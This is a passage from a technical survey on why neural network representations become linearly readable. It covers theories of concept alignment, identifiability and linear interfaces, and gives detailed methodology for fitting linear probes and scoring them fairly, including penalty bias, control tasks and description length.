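The raw inputs and the training targets have ratios of their own, ν_x and ν_y. Yang and colleagues solve the case of a linear network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error, whose output weights are always the best ones for the current representation. At the end of training, its alignment is

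α∞ = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Suppose the inputs contain the interaction as strongly as they contain shape, so ν_x = 1, and the targets contain it a quarter as strongly as they contain shape, so ν_y = 0.25. The square root of ν_x ν_y is 0.5, so α∞ = (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3. If either ratio is zero, alignment ends up perfect. Classification with separate labels for shape and colour usually meets this condition, because ν_y = 0. In next-token prediction, ν_y can be substantial because the target is a sample from a distribution.

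### Why alignment can rise and then fall

The square root in this formula comes from the way the modes grow. The strength λ of a mode, its squared length up to a constant, changes at the rate

dλ/dt = 2γaλ / (1 + γλ)²,

where a is the mode's strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets, and γ is larger the less the loss penalises large output weights. While λ is small, the denominator is about 1 and the mode grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to a. Once λ is large, the rate is about 2a/(γλ), so λ grows only like the square root of at. The ratio between two modes then settles at the square root of the ratio between their values of a.

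The product a resembles commonness times usefulness, because it multiplies how much a mode varies in the inputs by how much the targets depend on it. But under the commonness-times-usefulness law, a small product can mean the network loses an interaction altogether. Yang and colleagues' model has no bottleneck, so a small product only makes a mode grow more slowly.

In the worked example, a is four times as large for shape as for the interaction. If both modes start equally weak, the interaction grows only 5.6-fold (the fourth root of 1,000) while shape grows 1,000-fold. The alignment α is then about 0.99, but it falls towards 1/3 as the interaction catches up. The smaller the initial weights, the longer the exponential phase lasts and the closer α comes to 1. The time α spends near 1 grows with the logarithm of one over the initial scale. A researcher who stops training in this period would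 see alignment that looks perfect and permanent. With very large initial weights there is no exponential phase, and α never exceeds its final value.

Depth matters too. In a linear network with L hidden layers, the final ν of the last hidden layer is a weighted geometric mean,

ν = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) × ν_y^(L/(L+1)).

With one hidden layer, this is the earlier square root. With six hidden layers, it is 0.25^(6/7) = 0.305 in the example, which gives α = 0.53. As L grows, α approaches 0.6, the alignment of the targets. Extra layers therefore help only if the targets are more aligned than the inputs. In that case, alignment also rises from layer to layer within one network.

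Real networks are nonlinear, and a nonlinearity can create an interaction. For example, suppose a unit receives s + c and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Changing a circle to a square raises the unit's input by 2, whatever the colour. After ReLU, the same change raises the output by 2 for red objects but doesn't change it for blue ones. Yang and colleagues prove an attenuation law for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. In these networks, ReLU, its leaky variants and the S-shaped error function all multiply alignment by a factor between 0 and 1, so alignment is generally weaker just after the nonlinearity than just before it.

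The choice of nonlinearity also changes where training ends. Networks that use the error function can end close to the linear formula, while in ReLU networks alignment depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. When the targets contain no interaction, a linear network always reaches α = 1, but in the balanced case that Yang and colleagues solve, a ReLU network does so only if ν_x is at most 1.

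### Tests in image models, a language model and monkeys

Yang and colleagues trained small ResNets, a common type of image network, on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres that varied in size, orientation and background. They ran 20 random seeds for each setting. The highest alignment reached during training fell as they raised the scale of the initial weights from 0.03 to 30. Final alignment rose as they increased depth from two blocks of layers to eight, and it also rose from block to block within the eight-block network. In a simpler convolutional network, alignment peaked and then settled well below 1. These trends match the theory's predictions, though the networks violate most of its assumptions and the experiments did not test whether its formulas for linear networks predict the measured values.

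Yang and colleagues tested the attenuation law in pretrained models by removing nonlinearities. In DINOv3, an image model with 24 blocks, they replaced the GELU nonlinearity (a smooth version of ReLU) in one block at a time with a function that leaves its input unchanged, then measured the shape concept's alignment just after that block. Alignment rose or stayed the same at every layer. In the unmodified model, alignment rose with depth, as the theory predicts when targets are more aligned than inputs.

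They then made the same kind of change in the last block of Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google. The concepts were 18 pairs of languages, each represented by 80 word pairs such as "man" and *hombre*. Alignment rose for all 18 concepts, from an average of 0.207 to 0.242. They also trained a probe on half of each concept's word pairs and tested it on the other half. Average accuracy rose from 0.944 to 0.953, though it fell for one concept.

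Alignment increases consistently, but probe accuracy barely improves. Each test set had 80 words, so the average gain is less than one word per concept. The one decrease, from 0.850 to 0.838 for French–Spanish, is a difference of one word. Fifteen of the 18 concepts pair English with another language, so the 18 results are far from independent. Removing a nonlinearity also changes everything else the block computes, so only a comparison with other changes of similar size could show that the nonlinearity itself was lowering alignment.

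Yang and colleagues also looked for the effect of depth in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. They compared 88 recording sites in area V4 with 88 in the inferior temporal cortex, which comes later in visual processing. The two concepts were whether an object is natural and whether it has limbs. For both, alignment was 0.68 higher in the later area. For naturalness, a probe trained in one context and tested in the other had an accuracy of 0.655 in the later area and 0.389 in V4. The theory predicts an accuracy below one half when alignment is negative. The recordings fit the theory, but they provide little evidence about why, since nobody knows the brain's equivalents of ν_x and ν_y.

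### Identifiability

Other researchers study whether training could have led to a different representation. If two language models give every token the same probability in every context, the log-ratios between token probabilities are also the same in both. If the differences between token vectors also span the whole representation space in both models, solving the equations for these log-ratios shows that either model's last-layer representation is a fixed matrix times the other's, so the same concepts are linearly readable in both.

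*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) characterises models with equal probabilities without needing a diversity condition that earlier results relied on. It also considers linear patterns, such as "easy" differing from "easiest" in the same direction as "lucky" from "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, such a pattern holds either in all models with the same probabilities or in none. This could explain why well-trained models resemble one another, but not why a particular concept falls under "all" rather than "none".

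To predict that a linear probe can read every factor behind the data, a theory has to assume something about how the data were generated. One such assumption is that a few hidden factors, such as an object's size and position, generate each image, and that the factors for each class cluster around a centre. If the clusters are equally tight and have the von Mises–Fisher shape, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, then the log-ratio between the probabilities of any two classes is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant. A classifier trained with cross-entropy computes its own log-ratio as a weighted sum of its last representation. In a perfect classifier the two log-ratios are equal, so with enough different classes the representation is a linear map of the true factors, and a linear probe can read every one of them.

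The conclusion covers all the factors at once and doesn't rank them. It requires a perfect fit and a representation with room for every factor, so it leaves out the bottleneck that produces the ranking in *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*.

Lee and colleagues report that Reizinger and colleagues (2025) tested this theory on two image classifiers. Linear formulas applied to the second-to-last layer predicted human-annotated attributes, such as an object's size or position, significantly better than chance. This result falls well short of recovering all the factors, and many other theories would also predict it. Lee and colleagues also object that assumptions about the shape of the clusters are hard to justify for real data.

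### Linear interfaces

Architectural accounts derive linearity from how a network passes information between layers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the basic intuition that a neuron can read a concept in one step if the previous layer stored it as a direction, because a layer usually begins by computing weighted sums. A nonlinear code would take several layers to decode, which makes it inefficient in most cases.

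Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linearity is necessary. In a transformer, attention copies information between positions through a matrix, and the table of token vectors is also a matrix. Suppose one of these matrices reads a concept as w · h, where h is the representation and w is a fixed vector. In any two contexts with the same value of the concept, w · h must be the same, so the two representations can differ only at right angles to w. The information about the concept must therefore lie in the same subspace in every context.

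The theorem applies only to concepts that a linear formula can already recover in every context, so it assumes linear readability instead of explaining it and can't predict which concepts a network will store in this form. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that it may not cover concepts that act through nonlinear routes, such as the step that sets the attention weights.

In their most informative experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and removed a linear interface by replacing the usual table of token vectors with a small nonlinear network. In one run the transformer reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same representations got about 20%. In other runs the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. So a network without a linear interface at the end can compute an answer well without making it linearly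 readable.

Saurez and colleagues present this as an alternative to Jiang and colleagues' explanation based on training dynamics. But Jiang and colleagues also assume that the scores are dot products with token vectors, which is not true of the nonlinear network. So the experiment shows that the last step matters, but it doesn't support one theory over the other.

Saurez and colleagues also predict that the word for a concept should point in the concept's direction. For example, the representation of "France" should resemble that of "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In the language model LLaMA3-8B, this held for between 86% and 98% of attention heads (the units that copy information between positions), depending on the dataset. They then sorted descriptions into six classes of animal by comparing them with the class names alone. The best head got 84% right in LLaMA3-8B and 25% in the much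 smaller GPT-2 Small. Guessing would get 17%. Both models have the same linear interfaces, so the architecture can't explain why these concepts are so much more readable in LLaMA3-8B.

### Where the predictions differ

The theories disagree first about rare concepts that strongly affect the next token. In the theory of Jiang and colleagues, and in the identifiability results, such a concept becomes linear like any other, given enough data and training. Under the commonness-times-usefulness law, a more common concept may displace it if the bottleneck is narrow. Yang and colleagues assume that all classes are equally frequent, but extending their equation to classes of unequal frequency suggests that a network learns a rare concept slowly, because its product a is small.

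A common concept with no effect on the next token has zero usefulness, so the commonness-times-usefulness law predicts that the bottleneck discards it, but a rule based on frequency in pretraining data would favour it. In Yang and colleagues' linear model, *a* is zero for such a concept, so its mode neither grows nor shrinks. The concept stays readable if it was readable in the untrained network, which fits the idea that networks favour features already readable at initialisation.

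The theories also disagree about XORs. If shape and colour are both perfectly linear and nothing else is present, their XOR is not linearly readable, for the same reason as in the example with A and B. But under the commonness-times-usefulness law, the XOR is just another interaction, and the bottleneck can include it if it is common and useful enough.

| Theory | Rare but useful concept | Common but useless concept | XOR of two concepts | Early versus late in training |
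|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonness times usefulness | Readable if its product is large enough for the bottleneck | Unreadable, unless correlated with something useful | Readable if its own product is large enough | Applies only near the minimum of the loss |
| Log-odds and gradient descent | Linear at the last layer after enough training | No prediction, because every concept in the model affects the next token | Unreadable if both concepts are perfectly linear | Alignment rises towards 1 |
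| Concept alignment | Learned slowly, if the theory extends to unequal classes | As strong as it was at initialisation | Readable if inputs and targets both contain it | From small initial weights, alignment rises close to 1, then falls if inputs and targets both contain the interaction |
| Identifiability | Linear at the last layer | Unreadable at the last layer | Unreadable, unless it is itself a true factor | Applies only to a perfect fit |
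| Linear interfaces | Linear if a later step reads it through a matrix | No prediction | Linear if a later step reads it through a matrix | No prediction |

A good test uses concepts on which the theories disagree. A frequent, useful concept is a poor choice because nearly every theory predicts that it will be readable. An XOR that strongly affects the next token is much better, if the researcher lists the true factors beforehand. Otherwise, a defender of identifiability could count the XOR as a factor after a probe finds it.

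Jiang and colleagues predict that alignment rises steadily, while Yang and colleagues predict that it falls late in training. Copies of a network saved at different stages of training can distinguish the two theories. But the theories assume different losses, and a late fall under squared error would not count against Jiang and colleagues. The network therefore has to train on cross-entropy, for long enough that the interaction can catch up.

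## Fitting a linear probe and scoring readability

The theories predict probe scores, but a score depends on the probe as well as on the network. An experimenter who adjusts the labels, the layer or the regularization penalty after seeing the results can make almost any theory look right. The experimenter therefore sets the labels first, then splits the data, chooses the layer and token position, and fits the probe, leaving the test inputs unused until the end.

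### Labels, splits and layers

The inputs should vary enough that one label doesn't predict another. In *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), which studies how language models retrieve facts from a prompt, each prompt lists 20 objects in lettered boxes. One probe predicts a box's place in the list, and another predicts the object in it. The objects are in random order in every prompt, so knowing the object doesn't help a probe predict the box's place.

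The data should have three parts, one for training the probe, one for choosing the layer (validation) and one for testing. Choosing the layer with the best test score would bias the result upwards. If 30 layers had the same true accuracy and independent sampling errors of 2 percentage points, the best score would be about 4 points too high. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), which probes representations for whether a document is relevant to a search query, uses 60% of the queries for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. It keeps all the documents for a query in the same part.

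Paired prompts need to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of prompts built from the same example, one with a context that conflicted with the known answer and one without. When Yen split the prompts at random, many test prompts had a near-copy in the training data with the other label. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance, and rose to 0.56 when Yen kept the pairs together. Leakage can also raise scores. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps pairs together because a probe could otherwise use their shared question text as a shortcut. Names and sentence templates also need to stay on one side of the split. If "Paris" appears on both sides, a probe for capital cities may only have memorised the name.

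Researchers usually fit a probe to activations from either the last token or an average over all tokens. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first compared layers with everything else fixed, then kept the best five and compared probe types and token positions. For the language model Llama-3.3-70B, it used the average over tokens at layer 33.

The best layer on one dataset may be a poor choice for another. Yen's probes had a held-out accuracy of 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. On a new task, however, the layer 20 probe had an AUC of 0.63 and the layer 28 probe had 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A test of a theory should therefore use the layer the theory specifies, if it specifies one. Scoring each concept at its own best layer produces a ranking that doesn't describe any single layer's representation.

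### The loss

For a concept with numerical values, the usual probe is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and constant b that minimise

average of (y − w · h − b)² + λ‖w‖².

Here y is the label, h is the representation and λ is a penalty on large weights. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual choice is logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) and minimises

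average of [−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖².

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this loss on last-token representations and sets α on separate development data.

The penalty is necessary because a representation may have 4,096 dimensions when the researcher has only 1,000 labelled examples. Some set of weights will then almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. *RAPTOR* (2026) points out that in this situation the penalty affects the probe's accuracy and the direction it finds, as well as keeping the calculation stable.

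A single fit also gives no estimate of sampling error. *Shifting Mechanisms* reports the mean and standard deviation over eight repeats, each with 1,000 new training prompts and 1,000 new test prompts.

### Comparing concepts of different frequency

Accuracy is a poor way to compare concepts, because always answering "no" is 99% accurate for a concept that occurs in 1% of inputs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on yes cases and its accuracy on no cases. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe gives a random yes case a higher score than a random no case.

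Suppose a probe's scores have a bell-shaped distribution in both groups, and the averages are three standard deviations apart. The measures then treat a common and a rare concept very differently:

| Measure | Concept in 50% of inputs | Concept in 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 50% | 99% |
| Best accuracy of the probe | 93.3% | 99.4% |
| Balanced accuracy, threshold set for accuracy | 93.3% | 74.3% |
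| Balanced accuracy, threshold set for balance | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| R² | 0.69 | 0.08 |

The separation is equally good in both columns, but R² falls from 0.69 to 0.08. For a concept with variance v and a separation of Δ standard deviations, R² equals Δ²v / (1 + Δ²v). R² therefore rises with the concept's variance, which the commonness-times-usefulness law calls commonness. A ranking by R² can seem to confirm the law even if all the concepts are equally well separated. AUC avoids this problem, but it can be misleading on small datasets. Yen compared 108 claims of one kind with 62 of another, and at layer 28 the middle 95% of randomly drawn directions had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91.

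Wrong labels also lower the best possible score. If 5% of the labels for a balanced concept are wrong at random, a perfect probe reaches an accuracy of 95% and an R² of 0.81. The effect is larger for rare concepts. When a concept occurs in 1% of inputs and 1% of all labels are wrong at random, half of the inputs labelled "yes" don't contain the concept, and a perfect probe has an AUC of only about 0.75.

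Dividing R² by its ceiling corrects for this. If two annotators label the same inputs and make independent errors at the same rate, the correlation between their labels estimates the ceiling. Sometimes the ceiling can be calculated from how the data were generated. Kutluozen and colleagues generated scenes from lists of numbers, and their software rounded the number for the direction a person faces to one of four values. Even a perfect probe can then recover only which quarter of the range contained the original number, so the ceiling is 1 − 1/16, or 0.94. An R² of 0.90 would be 96% of that ceiling.

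### Scoring a subspace

In the general case, *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* predicts a subspace of the whitened interactions, so scores for a list of named concepts don't fully test that prediction. The researcher can instead treat the subspace's coordinates as concepts. Projecting each input's whitened interactions onto the predicted directions gives d numbers. A separate linear probe predicts each number, and the score is the average held-out R². Rotating the axes within the subspace changes the individual scores but not their average. The theory predicts an average near 1 inside the subspace and near 0 for directions orthogonal to it.

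A second method uses principal angles to compare the predicted subspace with an observed one, spanned by the d whitened directions that probes read best. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. Two planes that share one line and tilt by 30 degrees around it have principal angles of 0 and 30 degrees, so the average squared cosine is (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875.

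The average squared cosine between two subspaces needs a baseline, because two random d-dimensional subspaces of an N-dimensional space have an average of d/N, which is 0.25 for 10 dimensions out of 40. The researcher must also find the observed subspace on training data and score it on held-out data, since a search for the most readable directions will otherwise pick up noise.

### The variance trap

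Ridge regression has a bias that matters particularly here. Consider a direction in which the representations have variance v, uncorrelated with the other directions, and let c be its covariance with the label. Without a penalty, the best weight is c/v. With the penalty it is c/(v + λ), so the probe keeps only the fraction

v / (v + λ)

of the signal. With λ = 0.05, a direction of variance 1 keeps 95% and a direction of variance 0.01 keeps 17%.

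Suppose each direction encodes its own concept perfectly. The penalised probe then gives the first concept an R² of 0.998 and the second only 0.31, although a probe without a penalty would read both without error. If the network happens to give common interactions a larger variance, less common ones will score lower, and a theory that favours common directions will seem correct. The scores will also fall smoothly, whereas the commonness-times-usefulness law predicts a cut-off.

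In this simple case AUC would reveal the problem, because it depends only on the order of the probe's outputs, and multiplying them all by 0.17 doesn't change that order. But AUC also falls when the concept is spread over several directions or the training set is small, because the probe then relies too much on the directions with high variance. Penalised logistic regression has a similar bias, though there is no such simple formula for it.

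A fixed penalty exaggerated the benefit of training when Kutluozen and colleagues compared the image model DINOv3 with a copy that had random weights. The copy's representations had 14 to 29 times less variance. With the fixed penalty, probes for the positions of people and animals had an average R² of 0.88 in the trained model and 0.33 in the copy. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, so more than half of the apparent advantage of training had come from the fixed penalty.

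The most direct remedy is to whiten the representations, which gives every direction a variance of 1, so the penalty shrinks them all equally. The researcher has to calculate the whitening from the training data alone. Standardising each activation separately, as *Temporal Preference Concepts* does, is a weaker correction. If two activations each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98, their sum and difference, scaled to unit length, still have variances of 1.98 and 0.02. But whitening also magnifies directions that contain only noise. Dropping the directions with the least variance beforehand limits this noise but brings back the bias.

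Cross-validation reduces the bias against low-variance directions by choosing the penalty separately for each concept. It doesn't remove the bias, because the chosen penalty still shrinks those directions more than others. Kutluozen and colleagues try penalties from 0.001 to 100,000 within the training half of their data.

More data also helps, because many programs add the penalty to the sum of the squared errors instead of their average. The λ in the formula is then the program's setting divided by the number of examples. A setting of 50 gives λ = 0.05 with 1,000 examples and λ = 0.0005 with 100,000. At the smaller λ, a direction with variance 0.01 keeps 95% of its signal.

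Finally, the researcher can compare concepts whose directions have similar variance in the representation but different places in the theory's ranking. If the ranking still holds among these, the penalty can't be the reason it holds.

A related bias arises when two concepts coincide in the training data. According to *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the distance between their average activations strongly affects which one a probe learns. No penalty corrects this, so the training data must include cases where one concept appears without the other.

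### What a failed linear probe means

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a public competition in 2026, used a small network that detects eight yes-or-no features of short texts, such as whether the text mentions a food. Seven of the features were linear at a certain layer, and competitors had to find the eighth and explain it. A linear probe for the eighth feature, "country", had an AUC of 0.487, which is chance, while a small nonlinear probe had an AUC of 0.987. For each of the other seven, the two probes' AUCs differed by at most 0.001.

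The network used the same direction for food and country. The sign of a text's projection onto that direction indicated whether the text contained a food, and the size indicated whether it contained a country. Suppose, to simplify, that the projection is 3 for texts with only a food, 1 for texts with both, −1 for texts with only a country and −3 for texts with neither. All four kinds were about equally common, so the average projection is 0 for texts with a country and 0 for texts without one. When the averages are equal, logistic regression gives the direction a weight of zero. *Solving the BlueDot puzzle TAIS the velocity ring* reports that multiplying the projection by the sign for food raised a linear probe's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.93.

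The same solution reports that a linear probe for country reached 0.99 one layer earlier and 0.96 one layer later, so it would still be too broad to conclude that the network does not represent countries linearly. The network shows that such a code is possible, but BlueDot built it for a puzzle, so it is little evidence of how often such codes arise in ordinary training.

As Lee and colleagues note, a failed linear probe doesn't show that the network lacks the information. The network may hold it nonlinearly, at another layer or at another token. The probe may also have had too little data or too large a penalty. If the probe fails even on its training data, this suggests that the penalty is too large or the code is nonlinear. If it fails only on held-out inputs, it probably needs more examples.

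A nonlinear probe can help to tell these cases apart, which matters for the bottleneck theory. Under that theory, the network loses an interaction that doesn't fit, so both probes should fail unless the network can recompute the interaction from what it kept. If only the linear probe fails, the information has survived in a form the theory did not predict. But a nonlinear probe's success is weaker evidence about the network than a linear probe's. *Linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* notes that the more a probe can compute, the more a good score reflects the probe itself, which is why researchers also test probes on arbitrary control labels.

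### Stored linearly but not readable linearly

Linear probes can fail even when the network stores every concept as a direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation, the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, means that the representation h is a sum of fixed vectors, one per concept, each multiplied by the concept's value. Linear accessibility means that every concept also has a probe vector b for which b · h is within a tolerance ε of the concept's value.

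A representation can contain enough information to identify a concept without a linear probe being able to detect it. For example, a one-dimensional representation could store three concepts as 1, 2 and 3, with at most one present at a time. Its value identifies the concept exactly, but no threshold separates 2 from both 1 and 3, so a linear probe cannot detect the second concept.

With enough dimensions, concepts don't need orthogonal directions. If "cat" is stored as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), the probe vector (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Each probe vector needs to be nearly at right angles to the other concepts' storage vectors. Any remaining overlap is interference, which adds up over all the concepts present in an input.

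Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions, or neurons, a layer needs to store m concepts when at most k are present at once. A number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough for a nonlinear decoder. A linear decoder needs at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k), and a number proportional to k² log m is enough. The extra factor of k comes from the worst case, in which the interference from all k concepts has the same sign, so each overlap must be smaller than about ε/k. The lower bound also holds for yes-or-no concepts read with a threshold, and for probes with an added constant and a ReLU.

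*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers into these formulas. With a million concepts and 100 present at once, a nonlinear decoder needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000, while a typical transformer has 4,096. These figures are rough because they treat the unknown constants in the formulas as 1. The paper also shows that a linear probe can be perfectly accurate on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones.

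The worst case may be rare in practice. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, assumes random directions and requires success only with high probability on a given set of concepts. Interference then partly cancels, so a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is also enough for a linear decoder. The constants still matter. For a million concepts (m) with 100 present (k), Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions to keep every error below 0.5 with 99% probability, even without other noise. With 20 present, it gives about 3,060.

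A test of linear readability is even easier to pass, because it concerns one concept at a time and allows occasional mistakes. In 4,096 dimensions, the interference from 100 random directions has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.16. A probe with its threshold at 0.5 would be wrong on about 0.07% of inputs, and its AUC would be almost 1. But the average R² of a million uncorrelated concepts would be at most 0.004, because their R² values can add up to at most the number of dimensions. AUC and R² can therefore give opposite answers about whether a bottleneck of d dimensions limits the number of readable concepts to d, so anyone testing this has to choose between them before fitting the probes.

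## Checking that the probe has not learned the task itself

A probe can score well because the representation encodes a concept clearly, or because the probe is flexible enough to learn the concept from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves its whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A ranking of such scores would reflect the probe more than the network.

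### Probe capacity

A probe's capacity is the range of labellings it can fit. A linear probe on a d-dimensional representation has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and the constant. Fitting n training labels exactly means solving n equations of the form w · h + b = y, one per example. If the examples are in general position, meaning that they have no accidental alignments such as three points on a line, a solution exists for every labelling whenever d ≥ n − 1.

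Three points in a plane that are not all on one line have eight yes-or-no labellings, and a straight line can produce all of them. With four points, at least one labelling always fails. For example, no line can separate the corners of a square where exactly one of A and B is true from the other two corners. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 examples. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem shows that even with 8,194 examples, it can fit half of all possible labellings.

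Nonlinear probes have far more capacity than linear ones. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses both kinds on a 4,096-dimensional representation. The linear probe has 4,097 parameters, and the nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer of 256 units, has 1,049,089.

A probe with too much capacity for its training data can also miss a concept that is present. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe with 5,376 input dimensions and only 2,625 training examples. A follow-up used a positive control, which is a test that a working probe should pass. The score on it rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 852.

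Memorising arbitrary training labels raises a probe's held-out score only when parts of the input repeat, because nothing in the training data predicts a random label for an entirely new input. Most words in a test sentence also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that can identify the word can output its usual label. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found in *Pareto Probing* that a lookup table of this kind, without any network, gets 86% of English parts of speech right.

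### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measure how well a probe can memorise words by giving it a control task that it can learn only by memorising. Their real task was to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word, using representations from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they drew one of the 45 labels at random for each distinct word, in proportion to how often each part of speech occurs, and gave every occurrence of the word that label. "Run" might count as a preposition both in "a run" and in "they run".

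They trained the same kind of probe on both sets of labels and tested it on held-out sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
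| One much narrower hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The wide nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real labels and more than 20 points higher on the meaningless ones, so its small advantage is poor evidence that ELMo holds extra grammatical information in nonlinear form. But the linear probe also memorises a great deal. Narrower layers, larger weight penalties and fewer training sentences all improved selectivity at some settings with little loss on the real labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but did not reliably help.

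The nonlinear probe often labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected "looks plural" and "is a proper noun" separately and combined them. This matters for testing a theory about interactions, because if a probe can compute "A and B" itself, its success is weak evidence that the network computed it.

### Selectivity does not rank concepts

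Recent studies still use selectivity, and their results show why comparing concepts with it is risky. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme, the base word behind forms like "walk" and "walked". Linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones on average. Selectivity was about 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes, although linear probes in the early layers of English models had lexeme accuracies between 0.8 and 1.0. Li and Subramani attribute most of this accuracy to surface correlations.

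Another explanation is that the word form almost completely determines the lexeme. A probe could then solve the real task with a lookup table, just as it could solve the control task, so selectivity would be near zero even if the network represented lexemes perfectly.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) go further in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* and define linear readability as selectivity. They followed 12 concepts through the training of two models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Selectivity was negative throughout training for two of the concepts, the length of a word's grammatical link and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The control labels are easier to read than these concepts because they depend only on the word, while both concepts depend on context.

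The opposite happened with statistics about word sequences, such as how probable a word is after the previous one. Wang and colleagues kept the sequences in the training and test data separate, so the control probe's R² was negative and selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. Ranking the 12 concepts by selectivity would therefore partly reflect differences between their control tasks, so reporting both scores is more informative than reporting only the difference.

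### Choosing what to randomise

A control task tests for memorisation only if something appears in both the training and test data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, omits control tasks partly because no word appears in both sets. This is reasonable, since memorising labels for training words doesn't help the probe label words it has never seen.

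The same logic undermines some controls. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D and reports selectivity above 25 points for its main probe. No probe of any size can predict random answers to unseen questions better than chance. Control accuracy should therefore be about 25% for every probe, so selectivity here is just accuracy on the real task minus chance.

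If something other than words repeats across examples, the control labels should be assigned by that feature instead. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success from representations at different positions in a chain of reasoning, and position alone could predict success. One control assigns the same random label to every representation at a position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the success rate there. The control probes use the same penalty as the real ones. On average, the real probes' AUC was 0.284 higher than that of the within-position control in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes use information beyond position.

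Testing a probe against random labels can't show whether it relies on a shortcut that predicts the real labels. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a linear probe separated three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy and easily passed a test against 5,000 random shufflings of the labels, but differences in task format explained the whole result.

### Description length

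*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.2 bits when p is 0.87.

The receiver also needs the probe. In the online code, sender and receiver avoid transmitting it by training identical copies on the labels sent so far. They send the first block of labels without a probe, train on it, use the result to send the second block, train again on both blocks, and so on. With K possible labels, S blocks, and block i ending at label tᵢ, the total is

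L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Here is an invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no labels for each of two concepts, P and Q:

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Bits per label, P | Total, P | Bits per label, Q | Total, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
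| 101–200 | First 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| 201–400 | First 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 401–1,000 | First 400 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.4 | 240 |
| All | | | 330 | | 600 |

Without a probe, each set would take 1,000 bits to encode. P compresses by a factor of 3.0 and Q by 1.7. Even if probes trained on all 1,000 labels reached the same accuracy for both, Q would have the longer code, because its probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

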